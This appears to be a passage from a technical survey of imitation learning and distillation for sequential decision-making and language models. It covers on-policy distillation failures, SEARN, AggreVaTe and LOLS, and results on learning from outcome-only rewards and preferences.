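Even full distributions can mislead if a method compares candidate students on the wrong runs. Liu and colleagues prove this with a two-step task and two candidate policies. In the example below, which follows their construction, tasks of types A and B are equally common, and the teacher takes a certain shortcut on 1% of type A tasks.

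The worse student takes the shortcut on 99.99% of type A tasks but acts exactly like the teacher afterwards. The better student takes it 1% of the time, as the teacher does, but acts very differently from the teacher afterwards and slightly differently on type B tasks.

| Divergence from the teacher | Better student | Worse student |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, first action | 0 | 4.6 |
| Type A, after the shortcut | 18.4 | 0 |
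| Type B, first action | 0.009 | 0 |
| Average total on the student's own runs | 0.10 | 2.3 |

If training starts with the worse student, nearly all the type A runs it produces include the shortcut. On those runs, the better student's predictions have a divergence of 18.4, while the worse student's have only 4.6. The worse student also has a slightly lower divergence on type B runs, so a method that picks the candidate with the lowest divergence on the collected runs will keep the worse student. The better student would have the lower divergence on type A runs without the shortcut, but only one run in 20,000 is of that kind.

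This affects forward KL, reverse KL and several mixtures of the two, because the comparison penalizes the better student for a state it would reach in only 1% of its own type A runs. Liu and colleagues correct this by weighting each penalty by how likely the candidate is to reach the state, relative to the student that generated the run, with a maximum weight of 1. After the shortcut, the better student's weight is about 0.01, which reduces its penalty from 18.4 to about 0.18. The method also caps each run's total divergence at 1 so that a few extreme runs can't dominate.

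As published, the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in Π, so it can't train a large network directly. The counterexample also assumes that the method picks exactly between two fixed candidates, whereas a real network changes gradually and shares parameters across tasks. The counterexample still shows that more feedback of the same kind won't necessarily correct a bad starting point.

### Students that never reach a useful position

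Poor starting points are also a practical problem because when a weak student goes wrong in the first few turns, most of the teacher's feedback goes to attempts that can't succeed. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) gives an example using Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. A student with 0.6 billion parameters improved at first under ordinary on-policy distillation, then collapsed midway through training. It later recovered but remained below its teacher, which solved 64.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt. A student trained with the paper's proposed variant avoided the collapse and surpassed the teacher.

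The usual remedies give the teacher more control early in training. Qwen's recipe first fine-tunes the student on teacher text, and the two agent studies let the teacher act in the student's runs. Song and Zheng describe a related method, TrOPD, in which the teacher writes the start of an answer and the student continues it. The teacher's part shrinks as training proceeds. All of these methods make the training states less like the student's own, at least for a while, so the teacher can give useful feedback on more of them.

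### Teachers on text they would never write

Like any expert that rarely makes mistakes, a teacher model may not know how to recover from the student's.

In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in small models that solve problems with a Python interpreter. In ordinary text, a student tends to drift from its teacher gradually, but a single faulty tool call can suddenly insert a misleading result. In 800 sampled runs, the divergence between student and teacher rose sharply as such errors accumulated. The teacher's probabilities also became more spread out and erratic, which suggests greater uncertainty about how to continue.

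Their remedy reduces the teacher's influence at steps where the models disagree more than they did at the first step. Let dₖ be the average size of the difference between the two models' log probabilities for the tokens in step k. Apart from a small constant and an upper limit, the weight on the teacher's feedback is

wₖ = d₁/dₖ

If the differences at three successive steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.5. The teacher's influence falls after an error and rises again if the student recovers.

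The researchers combined this feedback with a reward for correct final answers and tested the combination on mathematics, science and coding problems. The table gives the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student across four benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final reward only | 25.4% |
| Final reward, teacher feedback until the first wrong tool call | 31.9% |
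| Final reward, equal weight on all teacher feedback | 34.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 36.3% |
| Adjusted teacher feedback only | 40.8% |
| Final reward and adjusted teacher feedback | 43.0% |

Discarding all feedback after the first wrong tool call did worse than keeping it all at full weight, so the teacher's comments on flawed attempts were useful on the whole, even though some were misleading.

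A larger teacher didn't necessarily help. When Zhong and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one, ordinary on-policy distillation produced a worse 0.6-billion-parameter student, but distillation with the adjusted weights produced a better one.

The weakness of this remedy is that wₖ falls when the two models disagree, whether the teacher is wrong or is right about a mistake that the student badly needs to correct. TrOPD also relies on how far the two models agree, and Song and Zheng point out that agreement doesn't establish that the teacher is correct. The weights worked well on average in these tests, but an overseer can't use them to decide which of the teacher's comments to believe.

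### Why long answers can go wrong

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem that can arise when a student learns from several teachers, even if the student can represent any policy. Developers often create this situation by penalising a student for moving far from its starting model, which then acts as a second teacher.

With equal weights, minimising the forward divergence gives the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities for each complete answer. Minimising the reverse divergence gives their geometric average, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If an expert assigns the right answer a probability of 99.9999% and a second teacher assigns equal probability to each of ten answers, the right answer gets 55% under the ordinary average and 99.7% under the geometric average. But a badly mistaken teacher can distort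 the geometric average more. With two possible answers, if the teachers assign the right one 90% and 0.01%, it gets 45% under the ordinary average and 3% under the geometric average.

The geometric average also depends on how well the teachers agree about the rest of the answer. Suppose the expert chooses the right first token 90% of the time and the starting model 50% of the time. For that token alone, the geometric average gives the right choice a probability of 75%. But each later token on which the teachers partly disagree multiplies the weight of the first token by a factor below 1. If that factor is 0.98 for each of 100 tokens after the right first token, and the teachers agree completely after the wrong one, the probability of the right first token falls to 28%.

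The student then prefers a wrong start because its teachers agree on how to continue from it. Di and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why on-policy distillation is fragile on long answers. Earlier experiments they review found that a teacher's guidance became less effective as the student's text grew longer, and that instability appeared first in later tokens, then spread to earlier ones. Those experiments are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that teachers' guidance is worse on unfamiliar text.

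## What does the value of each step add to a correction?

A correction gives a better action but doesn't show how much worse the learner's own choice would have been. This information matters most when the learner can't avoid every mistake and has to choose which ones to accept.

Suppose Π contains two policies. Policy A acts wrongly in 10% of the states it visits, and each error loses 0.1 points if the expert takes over afterwards. Policy B acts wrongly in 2% of its states, but each error loses 5 points. A loses 0.01 points per step on average and B loses 0.1, so over 20 steps A loses 0.2 points and B loses 2. An overseer who counts errors will still pick B. DAgger's bound, μHε, also ranks B ahead of A, because it treats every error as losing the maximum, μ = 5. The bound is 10 points for A and 2 for B.

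Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore agree with the expert in nearly every state it visits, and DAgger may learn that policy.

### Roll in, try each action, roll out

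Researchers found a way to price mistakes while working on structured prediction, where a program produces an output with many interdependent parts, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. Their approach, learning to search, builds the output one decision at a time:

1. Roll in to a state.
2. Try each available action in that state.
3. Roll out from each action to a finished output.
4. Score the finished outputs. The cost of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action.
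5. Train the learner to choose actions with low costs.

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduced SEARN, which uses its current policy both to roll in and roll out. The first policy is an expert that can see the correct output for each training example. In each round, SEARN trains a new classifier on the resulting costs and gives it a share β of the decisions. At the end, it removes the expert and scales up the other shares, as SMILe does.

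The share β has to be small because the costs assume that the current policy makes all the other decisions. This is true of any sequence in which the new classifier acts only once. The chance that it acts twice or more in H steps is at most (βH)²/2, so a small β keeps the resulting error small. With β = 1/H³ and 2H³ ln H rounds, the guarantee is

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 2H ln(H) × c + (1 + ln H) × R/H

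where c is the average cost of the classifiers' choices. A 20-step task would need about 48,000 rounds, and the last term would still allow a loss of 20% of R. Daumé and colleagues regard these settings as pessimistic, and in practice choose β and the number of rounds by testing on held-out data.

In the handwriting task that Ross and colleagues later used for DAgger, SEARN raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 82.4% to 90.6% by using neighbouring letters as clues and training on the learner's own predictions. The gain doesn't show that costs are useful, because here they gave the learner no more information than a correction would. Every wrong letter counted as one error, and the researchers calculated costs as if the expert would read all later letters correctly, so the right letter always had a cost of 0 and a wrong one a cost of 1.

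Knowing the value of each step could help more when Daumé and colleagues applied SEARN to summarising news articles, because the value of adding a word depends on what else will fit. They scored 250-word summaries by how many word pairs they shared with human summaries. SEARN scored 0.082, compared with 0.076 for their earlier system trained on the same data. But when SEARN could only select whole sentences, as the earlier system did, it scored 0.077. Most of the improvement therefore came from being able to drop parts of sentences, and SEARN provided a way to train a model to do that.

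### AggreVaTe

SEARN needs the current policy to finish the sequence after every action it tries, which may be impractical for a robot. AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) lets the expert finish instead. Otherwise it closely follows DAgger:

1. Start a run and pick a random step t.
2. Let the learner act until just before step t.
3. Try some action at step t.
4. Let the expert finish the run, and record the loss from step t onwards.
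5. After enough runs, pool the data and retrain as in DAgger, but train the policy to choose actions with a low expected loss.

The guarantee follows from the same online game as DAgger's, but with a different loss function. In round i, the loss of a policy π is now

Lᵢ(π) = 𝔼[ Vᵉ(s) − Qᵉ(s, π(s)) ]

where the average is over the states in πᵢ's runs. The performance difference lemma says that H × Lᵢ(πᵢ) is exactly J(expert) − J(πᵢ). Let ε be the lowest average loss of any single policy in Π over all the rounds, and γ_N the average regret as before. The rest of DAgger's argument then gives

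J(expert) − J(best of the N policies) ≤ H(ε + γ_N)

The factor μ has disappeared because each mistake is now weighted by how much it actually worsens the outcome. Ross and Bagnell's published bound differs slightly. It measures ε against the best action in each state rather than the expert's action, and it includes a term for the expert's share of the early decisions. That term vanishes as N grows.

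In the form above, ε can be negative. The expert's own policy has zero loss in every round, so if Π contains that policy, ε can't be more than zero. If some policy in Π consistently chooses better actions than the expert, ε is below zero and the learner can end up better than the expert.

In the twenty-step task, for example, the expert leaves the track at step 18, so corrections teach the learner to do the same, and it loses 3 points. With AggreVaTe, the learner sometimes tries the right action at step 18. If the expert then stays on track for the last two steps, the loss is 0, and the learner learns that the expert's usual choice was a mistake.

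These values take a lot of effort to collect. Ross and Bagnell point out that DAgger gets a label for every state in a run, while AggreVaTe may need a whole run to estimate the value of one action. They suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable, then refining it with AggreVaTe.

### Using values to train a neural network

In its basic form, AggreVaTe retrains on all its data in every round, which becomes slow for a large network. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) replaced this retraining with a gradient update. Its method, AggreVaTeD, adjusts the network using the expert's values for the learner's latest runs, then discards those runs.

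An example shows how such an update differs from learning from a correction. Suppose a driver approaching a junction can brake, slow down or accelerate. The network scores each action, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of feedback pushes each score up or down.

| Action | Value if the expert finishes | Learner's probability | Push from the correction "brake" | Push from values |
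|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10 | 50% | +0.50 | +0.95 |
| Slow down | 9 | 30% | −0.30 | +0.27 |
| Accelerate | 2 | 20% | −0.20 | −1.22 |

The correction discourages slowing down more than accelerating because the learner currently slows down more often, even though slowing down is almost as good as braking. Using the value of each step discourages accelerating and slightly encourages slowing down, because the value of slowing down is higher than the learner's current average of 8.1.

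Sun and colleagues tested AggreVaTeD on four simulated control tasks. In two of them, balancing a pole and swinging a jointed arm upright, a trained network supplied the expert's values, and the best learners beat their experts by 25% and 5.8%. In the other two, they estimated each value from one run of the expert. A walking robot beat its expert by 5.4%, and a hopping robot reached 97% of its expert's performance. These figures are for the best policy found so far in each run, so they may somewhat overstate how well the learners perform.

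In the arm task, a randomly initialised policy almost never earned a reward within 200 steps, so ordinary reinforcement learning failed completely in 6 of 10 trials. AggreVaTeD avoided this difficulty because the expert could finish the task from the states the learner reached. Sun and colleagues also prove that, in some tasks, learning from values can be exponentially faster than learning from rewards alone.

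In a fifth test, the learner had to work out how the symbols in images of handwritten equations depended on each other. AggreVaTeD attached 92.4% of symbols correctly, compared with 81.3% for cloning with the same type of network. Each figure has a reported margin of about 10 points, which weakens this evidence. DAgger scored 83.2%, but with a different kind of model, so comparing it with AggreVaTeD doesn't isolate the effect of values.

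The proof for AggreVaTe doesn't cover these networks because their loss isn't convex in the parameters, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

### An expert who is too good

AggreVaTe values each step as if the expert will finish the task, but in use the learner has to finish it alone. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same place. The short road is narrow with a cliff on each side, and the long road is safe. The expert can drive either, so the short road gets the better value. If every policy in Π eventually falls off the short road, a learner trained with AggreVaTe may still take it, even though some policies in Π could have managed the long road.

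The guarantee still holds in this case but is no longer useful, because ε is large. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the problem more generally, with an expert that gives its values for any state and action on request. The paper concludes that whether the learner can use these values effectively depends crucially on whether Π contains the expert's policy.

Ross and Bagnell also analyse the reverse arrangement, in which the expert acts until it reaches a state and the learner acts from there. The learner then finds out what happens when it takes each road itself. But the guarantee covers only policies that visit much the same states as the expert, so it excludes a policy that takes the long road.

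### An expert who isn't good enough

Chang and colleagues were more concerned with poor experts, such as the company's old program for laying out its web page. Their method, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), always uses the learner to reach the state, then tries every action. For each roll-out, the expert finishes with probability β, and the current learner does otherwise.

The expert shouldn't be the one to reach the states used for training, because the learner may then enter a room where it has had no training, as in the two-room task with the buttons. The expert's values are the same for both rooms, so they give the learner no reason to avoid the unfamiliar one. If the learner finishes the runs instead of the expert, its failures in that room lower the value of entering it. But this doesn't help a learner that can't tell the two doors apart, because it will enter the unfamiliar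 room half of the time whatever the values are.

They also show that letting only the expert finish can hide large improvements. In an example based on theirs, an agent can either patch a faulty function or rewrite it, then either submit its work immediately or run tests first. The learner can't base its decision about testing on the kind of fix. The expert always patches and never tests.

| Loss | Without tests | With tests |
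|---|---|---|
| Patch | 10 | 9 |
| Rewrite | 11 | 0 |

If the expert finishes, the loss is 10 after patching and 11 after rewriting, so the learner patches. After patching, testing reduces the loss from 10 to 9, so the learner tests. The learner is now better than the expert, but changing only its first decision, from patching to rewriting, would reduce its loss to zero. The expert's roll-outs don't show this because the expert never tests after rewriting.

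With β = ½, half of the roll-outs use the learner's habit of testing. The average cost is then 9.5 for patching and 5.5 for rewriting, so the learner switches to rewriting.

A policy is locally optimal if no change to a single decision would improve it. The learner that patches and tests isn't locally optimal, and Chang and colleagues prove that the loss from using only the expert's roll-outs can be arbitrarily large in such cases.

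### What mixing guarantees

The guarantee for LOLS combines two kinds of regret. Let π be a policy picked at random from the training rounds, and let Gₕ be the most that π could gain if some policy in Π chose its action at step h and π made all its other decisions. Then

β(J(expert) − J(π)) + (1 − β) Σₕ Gₕ ≤ Hδ

where δ is the average training error per step. Suppose β = ½ and Hδ = 1. If the learner does exactly as well as the expert, the possible gains from one-step changes add up to at most 2. If the learner beats the expert by 10 points, they can add up to 12. A learner with a poor teacher may therefore still have much to gain from one-step changes, but only if it is already much better than the teacher.

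The error δ may not go to zero, even with unlimited data and no limits on Π, because the best action can differ between the expert's roll-outs and the learner's. In the bug example, the lowest loss from any first choice is 10 if the expert finishes and 0 if the learner that tests finishes. These average 5, but no single choice has an average loss below 5.5. The difference of 0.5 counts towards δ.

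LOLS also isn't guaranteed to reach a local optimum quickly from a bad starting point. Chang and colleagues construct tasks in which any algorithm that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of 2ᴴ updates, or about a million for 20 steps. This holds even if the algorithm has the exact loss of every neighbouring policy. A local optimum can also be far from the best policy if improving on it requires two changes at once.

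### Tests with good, poor and bad experts

Chang and colleagues tested the theory on dependency parsing, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. They used three experts. The good one chose actions that led to the best parse still possible after any earlier mistakes. The poor one chose a good action when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise. The bad one always chose arbitrarily among the legal actions.

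The table gives the percentage of words attached correctly. In the first three columns of results, the learner reached the states.

| Expert | Expert finishes | Either finishes (LOLS) | Learner finishes | SEARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 84.0 |
| Poor | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 63.4 |

Mixing made almost no difference with the good expert but helped a lot with the others. It did slightly better than the learner's roll-outs alone even when the expert acted arbitrarily, although the theory doesn't predict that such an expert would be useful.

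Letting the expert reach the states gave worse results in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was when the good expert reached the states and the learner finished, which scored 88.2%, compared with 86.9% when the expert did not reach them.

Mixing lowers accuracy when the expert is already optimal. On a second task, labelling each word's part of speech, the learner scored 95.6% when the expert finished each sequence and 94.1% with LOLS. SEARN scored 94.9%, which contradicts the paper's statement that LOLS beat it on every task.

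Later work on neural networks also casts doubt on the rule that training should always use states the learner reached. *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019) reports that training on the expert's states gave the best results in preliminary experiments, and cites earlier studies with the same finding. It suggests that the learner's early states are too noisy to be worth training on, especially if the network can nearly match the expert. This fits the results on cloning a clean expert in Π.

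### What the overseer must be able to do

To supply values, an overseer must be able to finish a task from the learner's states, or at least estimate how well that would go. To compare several actions in the same state, the overseer must also be able to return to that state. This is easy when the state is a piece of text. Returning a coding agent to an earlier state requires a saved copy of its files and running programs, and an email it has already sent can't be taken back. AggreVaTe doesn't need to return to a state because it tries only one action per run, but it then has to compare actions across different runs.

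Trying every option at every step can take a lot of work. If a coding session has 80 turns and the agent considers 10 commands at each, trying them all takes 800 roll-outs with a total of 31,600 further turns, compared with 80 answers for DAgger. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *SEARNN*, which applied learning to search to neural networks that write text. Scoring every option there requires a roll-out for each word in the vocabulary at every step. They reduced training time considerably by trying only a sample of the words, and still did better than cloning on machine translation.

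Chang and colleagues describe a version of LOLS for cases where the overseer can score only one finished output per input. On a small share of inputs, it picks a step and one of K actions at random, finishes the output, and multiplies the resulting loss by K. Multiplying by K makes the estimate correct on average, because the method tries each action only 1/K of the time. But the estimates are noisy, and halving the part of the regret that comes from limited data takes about eight times as many inputs.

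The overseer must also be able to finish well after a bad start. For some tasks, a program that has the correct answer can do this easily. If the loss is the number of wrong labels, the program finishes best by giving every remaining item its correct label. Translation is harder because the best ending depends on what the learner has already written. Leblond and colleagues note that finding the best ending under BLEU, a standard score for translations, often takes too much computation, so they let the expert copy the correct translation instead.

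Copying can give misleading values. Suppose the correct translation is "The cat sat on the mat" and the learner begins with "On the mat". An expert that copies the correct translation from its fourth word onwards produces "On the mat on the mat", which gives the learner's start a very low value, even though a better expert would have continued it as "On the mat sat the cat".

*Learning Beam Search Policies via Imitation Learning* (Negrinho, Gormley and Gordon, 2018) studies tasks, including sequence labelling and sentence parsing, where a program can calculate the loss of the best possible ending even for a bad partial output. The learner uses beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps only the k most promising, called the beam. The loss of a beam is the loss of the best output it can still lead to.

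For example, suppose k = 2 and the four candidates can still lead to losses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the learner keeps the candidates with 1 and 3, its mistake raises the lowest loss it can reach from 0 to 1. Earlier methods would either stop there or put the best candidate back. If the loss that each partial output can still lead to is known, training can continue from the beam the learner chose, so it also learns to choose well after a mistake. This approach also has the strongest guarantee of the three.

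Negrinho and colleagues point out that several of their training losses require only the best candidate in each set, not the cost of every one. An overseer who can compare partial outputs but not score them could therefore still train a learner to recover from its mistakes, though this feedback wouldn't show which mistakes are more serious.

### Early tests on language models

Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, applied these ideas to language models. They used a "guide" model that could start a text or complete one the learner had started, and a reward function that scored the finished text. The guide was the same supervised fine-tuned model that the learner started from, so it was a fairly weak expert.

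The combinations correspond to familiar methods. If the learner both starts and finishes the text, the result is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the guide finishes the text instead, the result is AggreVaTeD. The researchers also introduced PPO++, in which the guide starts some of the texts and the learner finishes all of them.

One test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. A Llama 2 model compared each summary with one that people had preferred, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

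| Method | Who starts | Who finishes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | 44.3% |
| AggreVaTeD | Learner or guide | Guide | 49.0% |
| PPO | Learner | Learner | 54.3% |
| PPO++ | Learner or guide | Learner | 55.0% |

AggreVaTeD improved on the guide, as the theory allows, but did worse than both methods that let the learner finish. The researchers explain that imitation limits AggreVaTeD to what it can learn from the guide's values, whereas PPO++ uses the guide only to reach useful states. They trained each model only once, so the small difference between PPO and PPO++ is not convincing.

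D²LOLS is meant to avoid the error that mixed roll-outs can leave in LOLS. It trains with the guide's values first and then switches to PPO++. In theory, if the updates are cautious enough, the final policy is at least as good as the guide and also locally optimal. The experiments used PPO, which only approximates those updates. On CommonGen, where a model writes a sentence using given words, D²LOLS scored 16.96 on one of the standard measures and PPO scored 16.91, a difference well within the variation between runs.

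These experiments show that a language model can learn from another model's completions of its own text and become better than that model. They don't show how useful a much stronger model would be as the guide. A stronger guide could recover from more bad openings, but its values might also favour openings that only the guide could complete well. Value-based process rewards, which score the steps in a model's reasoning, require the same choice of whose completions to use.

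## Can final judgments alone be enough?

Estimating the value of every step takes many roll-outs, while a final judgment can be as simple as running the tests on a finished patch. If final judgments were enough, an overseer would never have to evaluate the individual steps in a sequence. Whether they are enough depends mostly on how often the learner's attempts already succeed.

### A hidden path

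Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one sequence of choices passes. The overseer says only whether a finished sequence passed. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences and each failure rules out just one, so a learner with no other information needs about 524,000 attempts on average. An overseer who names the right choice at each step reveals the passing sequence in 20 answers.

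Each of those answers provides one bit of information. A pass-or-fail verdict is informative only when the result is in doubt, and the first one provides about 0.00002 bits because the learner could have predicted a failure with near certainty.

Sun and colleagues proved regret bounds for this kind of task. The learner moves through a tree, going left or right at each step, and receives a random penalty at the endpoint it reaches, where the average penalty can differ between endpoints. If the tree has S states, any method that learns only from these penalties has total regret of at least order √(SN) over N attempts. AggreVaTe, which can query the expert's exact values, has total regret of order log S.

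The values help because each one can rule out half of the remaining endpoints. If the learner goes right at the first step and the values show that left was better, it never has to visit the right half of the tree again. Twenty such exclusions reduce about a million endpoints to one. A tree with 20 successive two-way choices has about 2.1 million states, so bringing the average regret per attempt down to 0.1 takes on the order of 210 million attempts without values and 150 with them, ignoring constants.

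Values estimated from single roll-outs are noisy, and a learner that treated each one as exact might permanently exclude the wrong half, so it has to shift its probabilities gradually. Its total regret then grows with √N, but still depends on the size of the tree only through log S. The theorem assumes an optimal expert. For general tasks with a finite number of states, Sun and colleagues find that their guarantee has a smaller advantage over that of a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, a factor of about √(HAS), where A is the number of actions.

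### Replacing step rewards with totals

Jia and colleagues proved that total rewards are nearly as useful as a reward for every step if a set of trajectories covers the relevant states and actions well. This seems to support relying on final judgments alone.

Their method works out step rewards from the totals. Let F be a set of candidate functions, each of which gives a reward for any action in any state, and let yᵢ be the total reward of trajectory i. The learner picks the function r in F that minimises

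Σᵢ ( Σₕ r(sₕⁱ, aₕⁱ) − yᵢ )²

This is ordinary least-squares regression, except that each prediction is a sum over the steps of a trajectory. The learner fits the function on half of the data and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half. Any algorithm that learns from recorded step rewards can then be trained on that second half.

Theorem 1 in their paper says how well the fitted function predicts the total reward of a policy π other than the one that collected the data. Suppose that totals lie between 0 and 1 and that F contains the true reward function. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

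|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √( C(π) log(|F|/δ) / n )

Here Ĵ(π) is the total that the fitted function predicts for π, and c is a constant. C(π) measures coverage. For each step, state and action, we divide the probability that π reaches that state and takes that action by the same probability for the policy that collected the data. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If it is 10, then at every step π is at most ten times as likely as the data policy to reach a given state and take a given action there.

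Even with true step rewards, reaching a regret of Δ can take on the order of C/Δ² trajectories in the worst case. Having only total rewards therefore increases the number needed by at most a factor that is a power of H. This factor can still matter in practice because the bound on n grows with H³, so a task ten times as long may need a thousand times as many trajectories. The basic method also needs good coverage of every policy it might choose. A variant that scores each policy with a pessimistic estimate needs good coverage of only the best policy.

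### Why the errors don't hide in the totals

The regression could overrate early steps and underrate later ones by the same amount. The totals would still fit, but a new policy might choose the overrated steps and look much better than it is.

An example with roads shows why good coverage prevents this. Roads A and B lead to a bridge, and roads C and D lead on from it. Drivers report only total times: 50 minutes for A then C, 60 for A then D, and 45 for B then D. Nobody has driven B then C, but it must take 50 + 45 − 60 = 35 minutes, which makes it the fastest route. The reports don't determine the time for any single road, since A could take 20 minutes and C 30, or each could take 25. But every set of road times that fits the reports gives 35 minutes for B then C.

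The proof extends this argument to longer sequences. Suppose many different paths run through a state and the totals fit on nearly all of them. Then the error that builds up before that state must be almost the same on every path into it, and the error afterwards must almost cancel it. The errors also nearly cancel under a new policy that passes through the same states.

All of this depends on the routes meeting. If the time for road C depended on how the driver had reached the bridge, we could learn nothing about the fourth route from the three reports.

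### Covering steps and covering whole sequences

C(π) compares probabilities of single states and actions. A much stricter measure compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues point out that the difference between the two measures can be exponential in H.

Suppose a learner fills in a form with 20 two-choice questions. It sees one question at a time, without its earlier answers, and at the end it receives only the number it got right. In randomly completed forms, each answer to each question appears half of the time, so C(π) is at most 2. The perfect form appears on average once in 1,048,576 forms, so the measure for whole trajectories is 1,048,576.

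The learner can nevertheless work out every answer from the scores of 1,000 random forms, although there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of them is perfect. For example, forms with the right answer to question 7 score one point more on average than forms with the wrong one. The other 19 questions make scores vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so in 1,000 forms the one-point difference is about seven times its standard error.

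The hidden path also has 20 choices and 1,048,576 sequences, but each choice counts only if all the earlier ones were right. Random attempts reach the right last state and take the right action there once in 1,048,576 times, so C(π) for the successful policy is 1,048,576. Theorem 1 still holds, but its bound is useless without an enormous amount of data.

The two results also compare different kinds of feedback. Every step on the hidden path except the last earns zero, so a learner given each step's reward would learn nothing more than it would from the total. Sun and colleagues' expert instead supplies values, which include the rewards still to come. Jia and colleagues show that totals can replace step rewards, but their theorem doesn't cover values or corrections.

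Language models that write token by token are a difficult case for the theorem. Each state contains all the text written so far, which means two different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that the two kinds of coverage are then essentially the same. The theorem helps more in tasks such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

### What a pretrained model supplies

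Even the stricter measure can be small if the learner starts from a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model passes 5% of the time on every prompt. A policy that writes only the model's passing answers, in the same proportions, always passes and gives each of those answers 20 times the probability that the model does. Its coverage is therefore 20, or 1/p for a success rate of p, however long the answers are.

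A simple way to use final judgments is to sample many answers, discard the failures and clone the rest. The learner's own passing answers then serve as demonstrations, so the log-loss analysis of cloning applies. If Π contains the imagined policy and 999 others, as in the earlier example, 1,000 passing answers limit the clone's failures to about 2% of its runs. Collecting that many takes about 20,000 attempts if 5% succeed, but about a billion if one in a million succeeds.

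Small improvements at each step compound quickly. On the hidden path, a learner that makes the right choice 90% of the time completes the path in 12% of its attempts, so it needs about eight attempts on average to succeed once. At the same accuracy, a 200-step path would take about 1.4 billion. Pretraining can make tasks of a given length manageable, but longer tasks still require more attempts.

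An average success rate can also mislead. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half has a success rate of 50%, but it produces no passing answers to the problems it still has to learn.

Sun and colleagues' test with handwritten equations gives early evidence that a good starting point can keep reinforcement learning on final scores from failing. Reinforcement learning from a random start attached 25.6% of symbols correctly, compared with about 15% for an untrained network. Starting from a clone of the expert raised the result to 82.6%. But the clone alone scored 81.3%, and the margins of error were around 10 points, so training on final scores added little or nothing to the clone's performance.

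### Choosing between two finished answers

An overseer can also compare finished answers instead of scoring them. Jia and colleagues extend their result to this case with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the overseer prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ is

e^r(τ) / ( e^r(τ) + e^r(τ′) )

where r(τ) is the total reward of τ. The learner picks the reward function that makes the observed preferences most likely. Preferences can't reveal a constant added to every total, but such a constant has no effect on which policy is best.

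The error bound depends on C and H as before but gains a factor of R × e^(2R), where R is the range of the totals. This factor is about 7 when R is 1 and about 110,000 when R is 5. When answers differ greatly in quality, comparisons are too predictable to measure the gap. An overseer who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers an answer that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time and one that is 6 points better 99.8% of the time. According to Jia and colleagues, the exponential dependence on R comes from the Bradley–Terry model, not from their proof.

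They also prove a bound of this form for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without fitting a separate reward function. The proof requires Π to contain the best policy for DPO's objective, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. It also assumes a limit on how far any policy in Π can differ from the starting model on any trajectory. For models that write token by token, coverage of single steps again gives no real advantage over coverage of whole answers.

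### When the learner must find its own data

The discussion so far assumed that the data already existed. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has to collect its own trajectories and sees only their totals. The paper replaces C(π) with coverability, the best coverage of all policies in Π that any data set could achieve. Coverability is 2 for the form with 20 questions and 1,048,576 for the hidden path if Π allows every sequence of choices. It can never exceed the number of policies in Π, so prior knowledge that narrows Π makes the search easier.

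Their algorithm fits a value function and step rewards together. Among the pairs that agree with the totals so far, it favours those that promise a high reward, which pushes the learner to try options it knows little about. It then follows the policy that looks best for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, with one run for each h. To reach a regret of Δ, it needs on the order of

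C_cov × d × H³ / Δ²

runs, where C_cov is coverability and d measures the size of the sets of candidate functions. A comparable algorithm with step rewards needs only about a factor of H fewer. The guarantee also extends to preferences, with the overseer comparing each new attempt with one by the reference policy.

These sets must contain the true rewards and values and satisfy Bellman completeness, which roughly means that looking one step further ahead from any candidate value function must give another function the learner can represent. The optimisation is impractical for large networks. Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for tasks where each action has a single predictable result, as when a model adds a word to a text. In these tasks, the reward for a step equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state. The learner can therefore use any candidate value function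 to predict the total reward and check it against the overseer's score, without a separate reward function.

Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward function first and then using it to explore can fail, no matter how much data the learner collects. A wrong reward function can keep the learner where new attempts provide no evidence that the function is wrong.

In some two-step tasks, learning from totals also takes exponentially more runs than learning from step rewards. The learner knows how its actions change the state, and the rewards depend on d unknown numbers through a fairly simple formula. With step rewards, about d²/Δ² runs are enough. With totals, the number of runs needed to come within 0.1 of the best policy grows exponentially with d.

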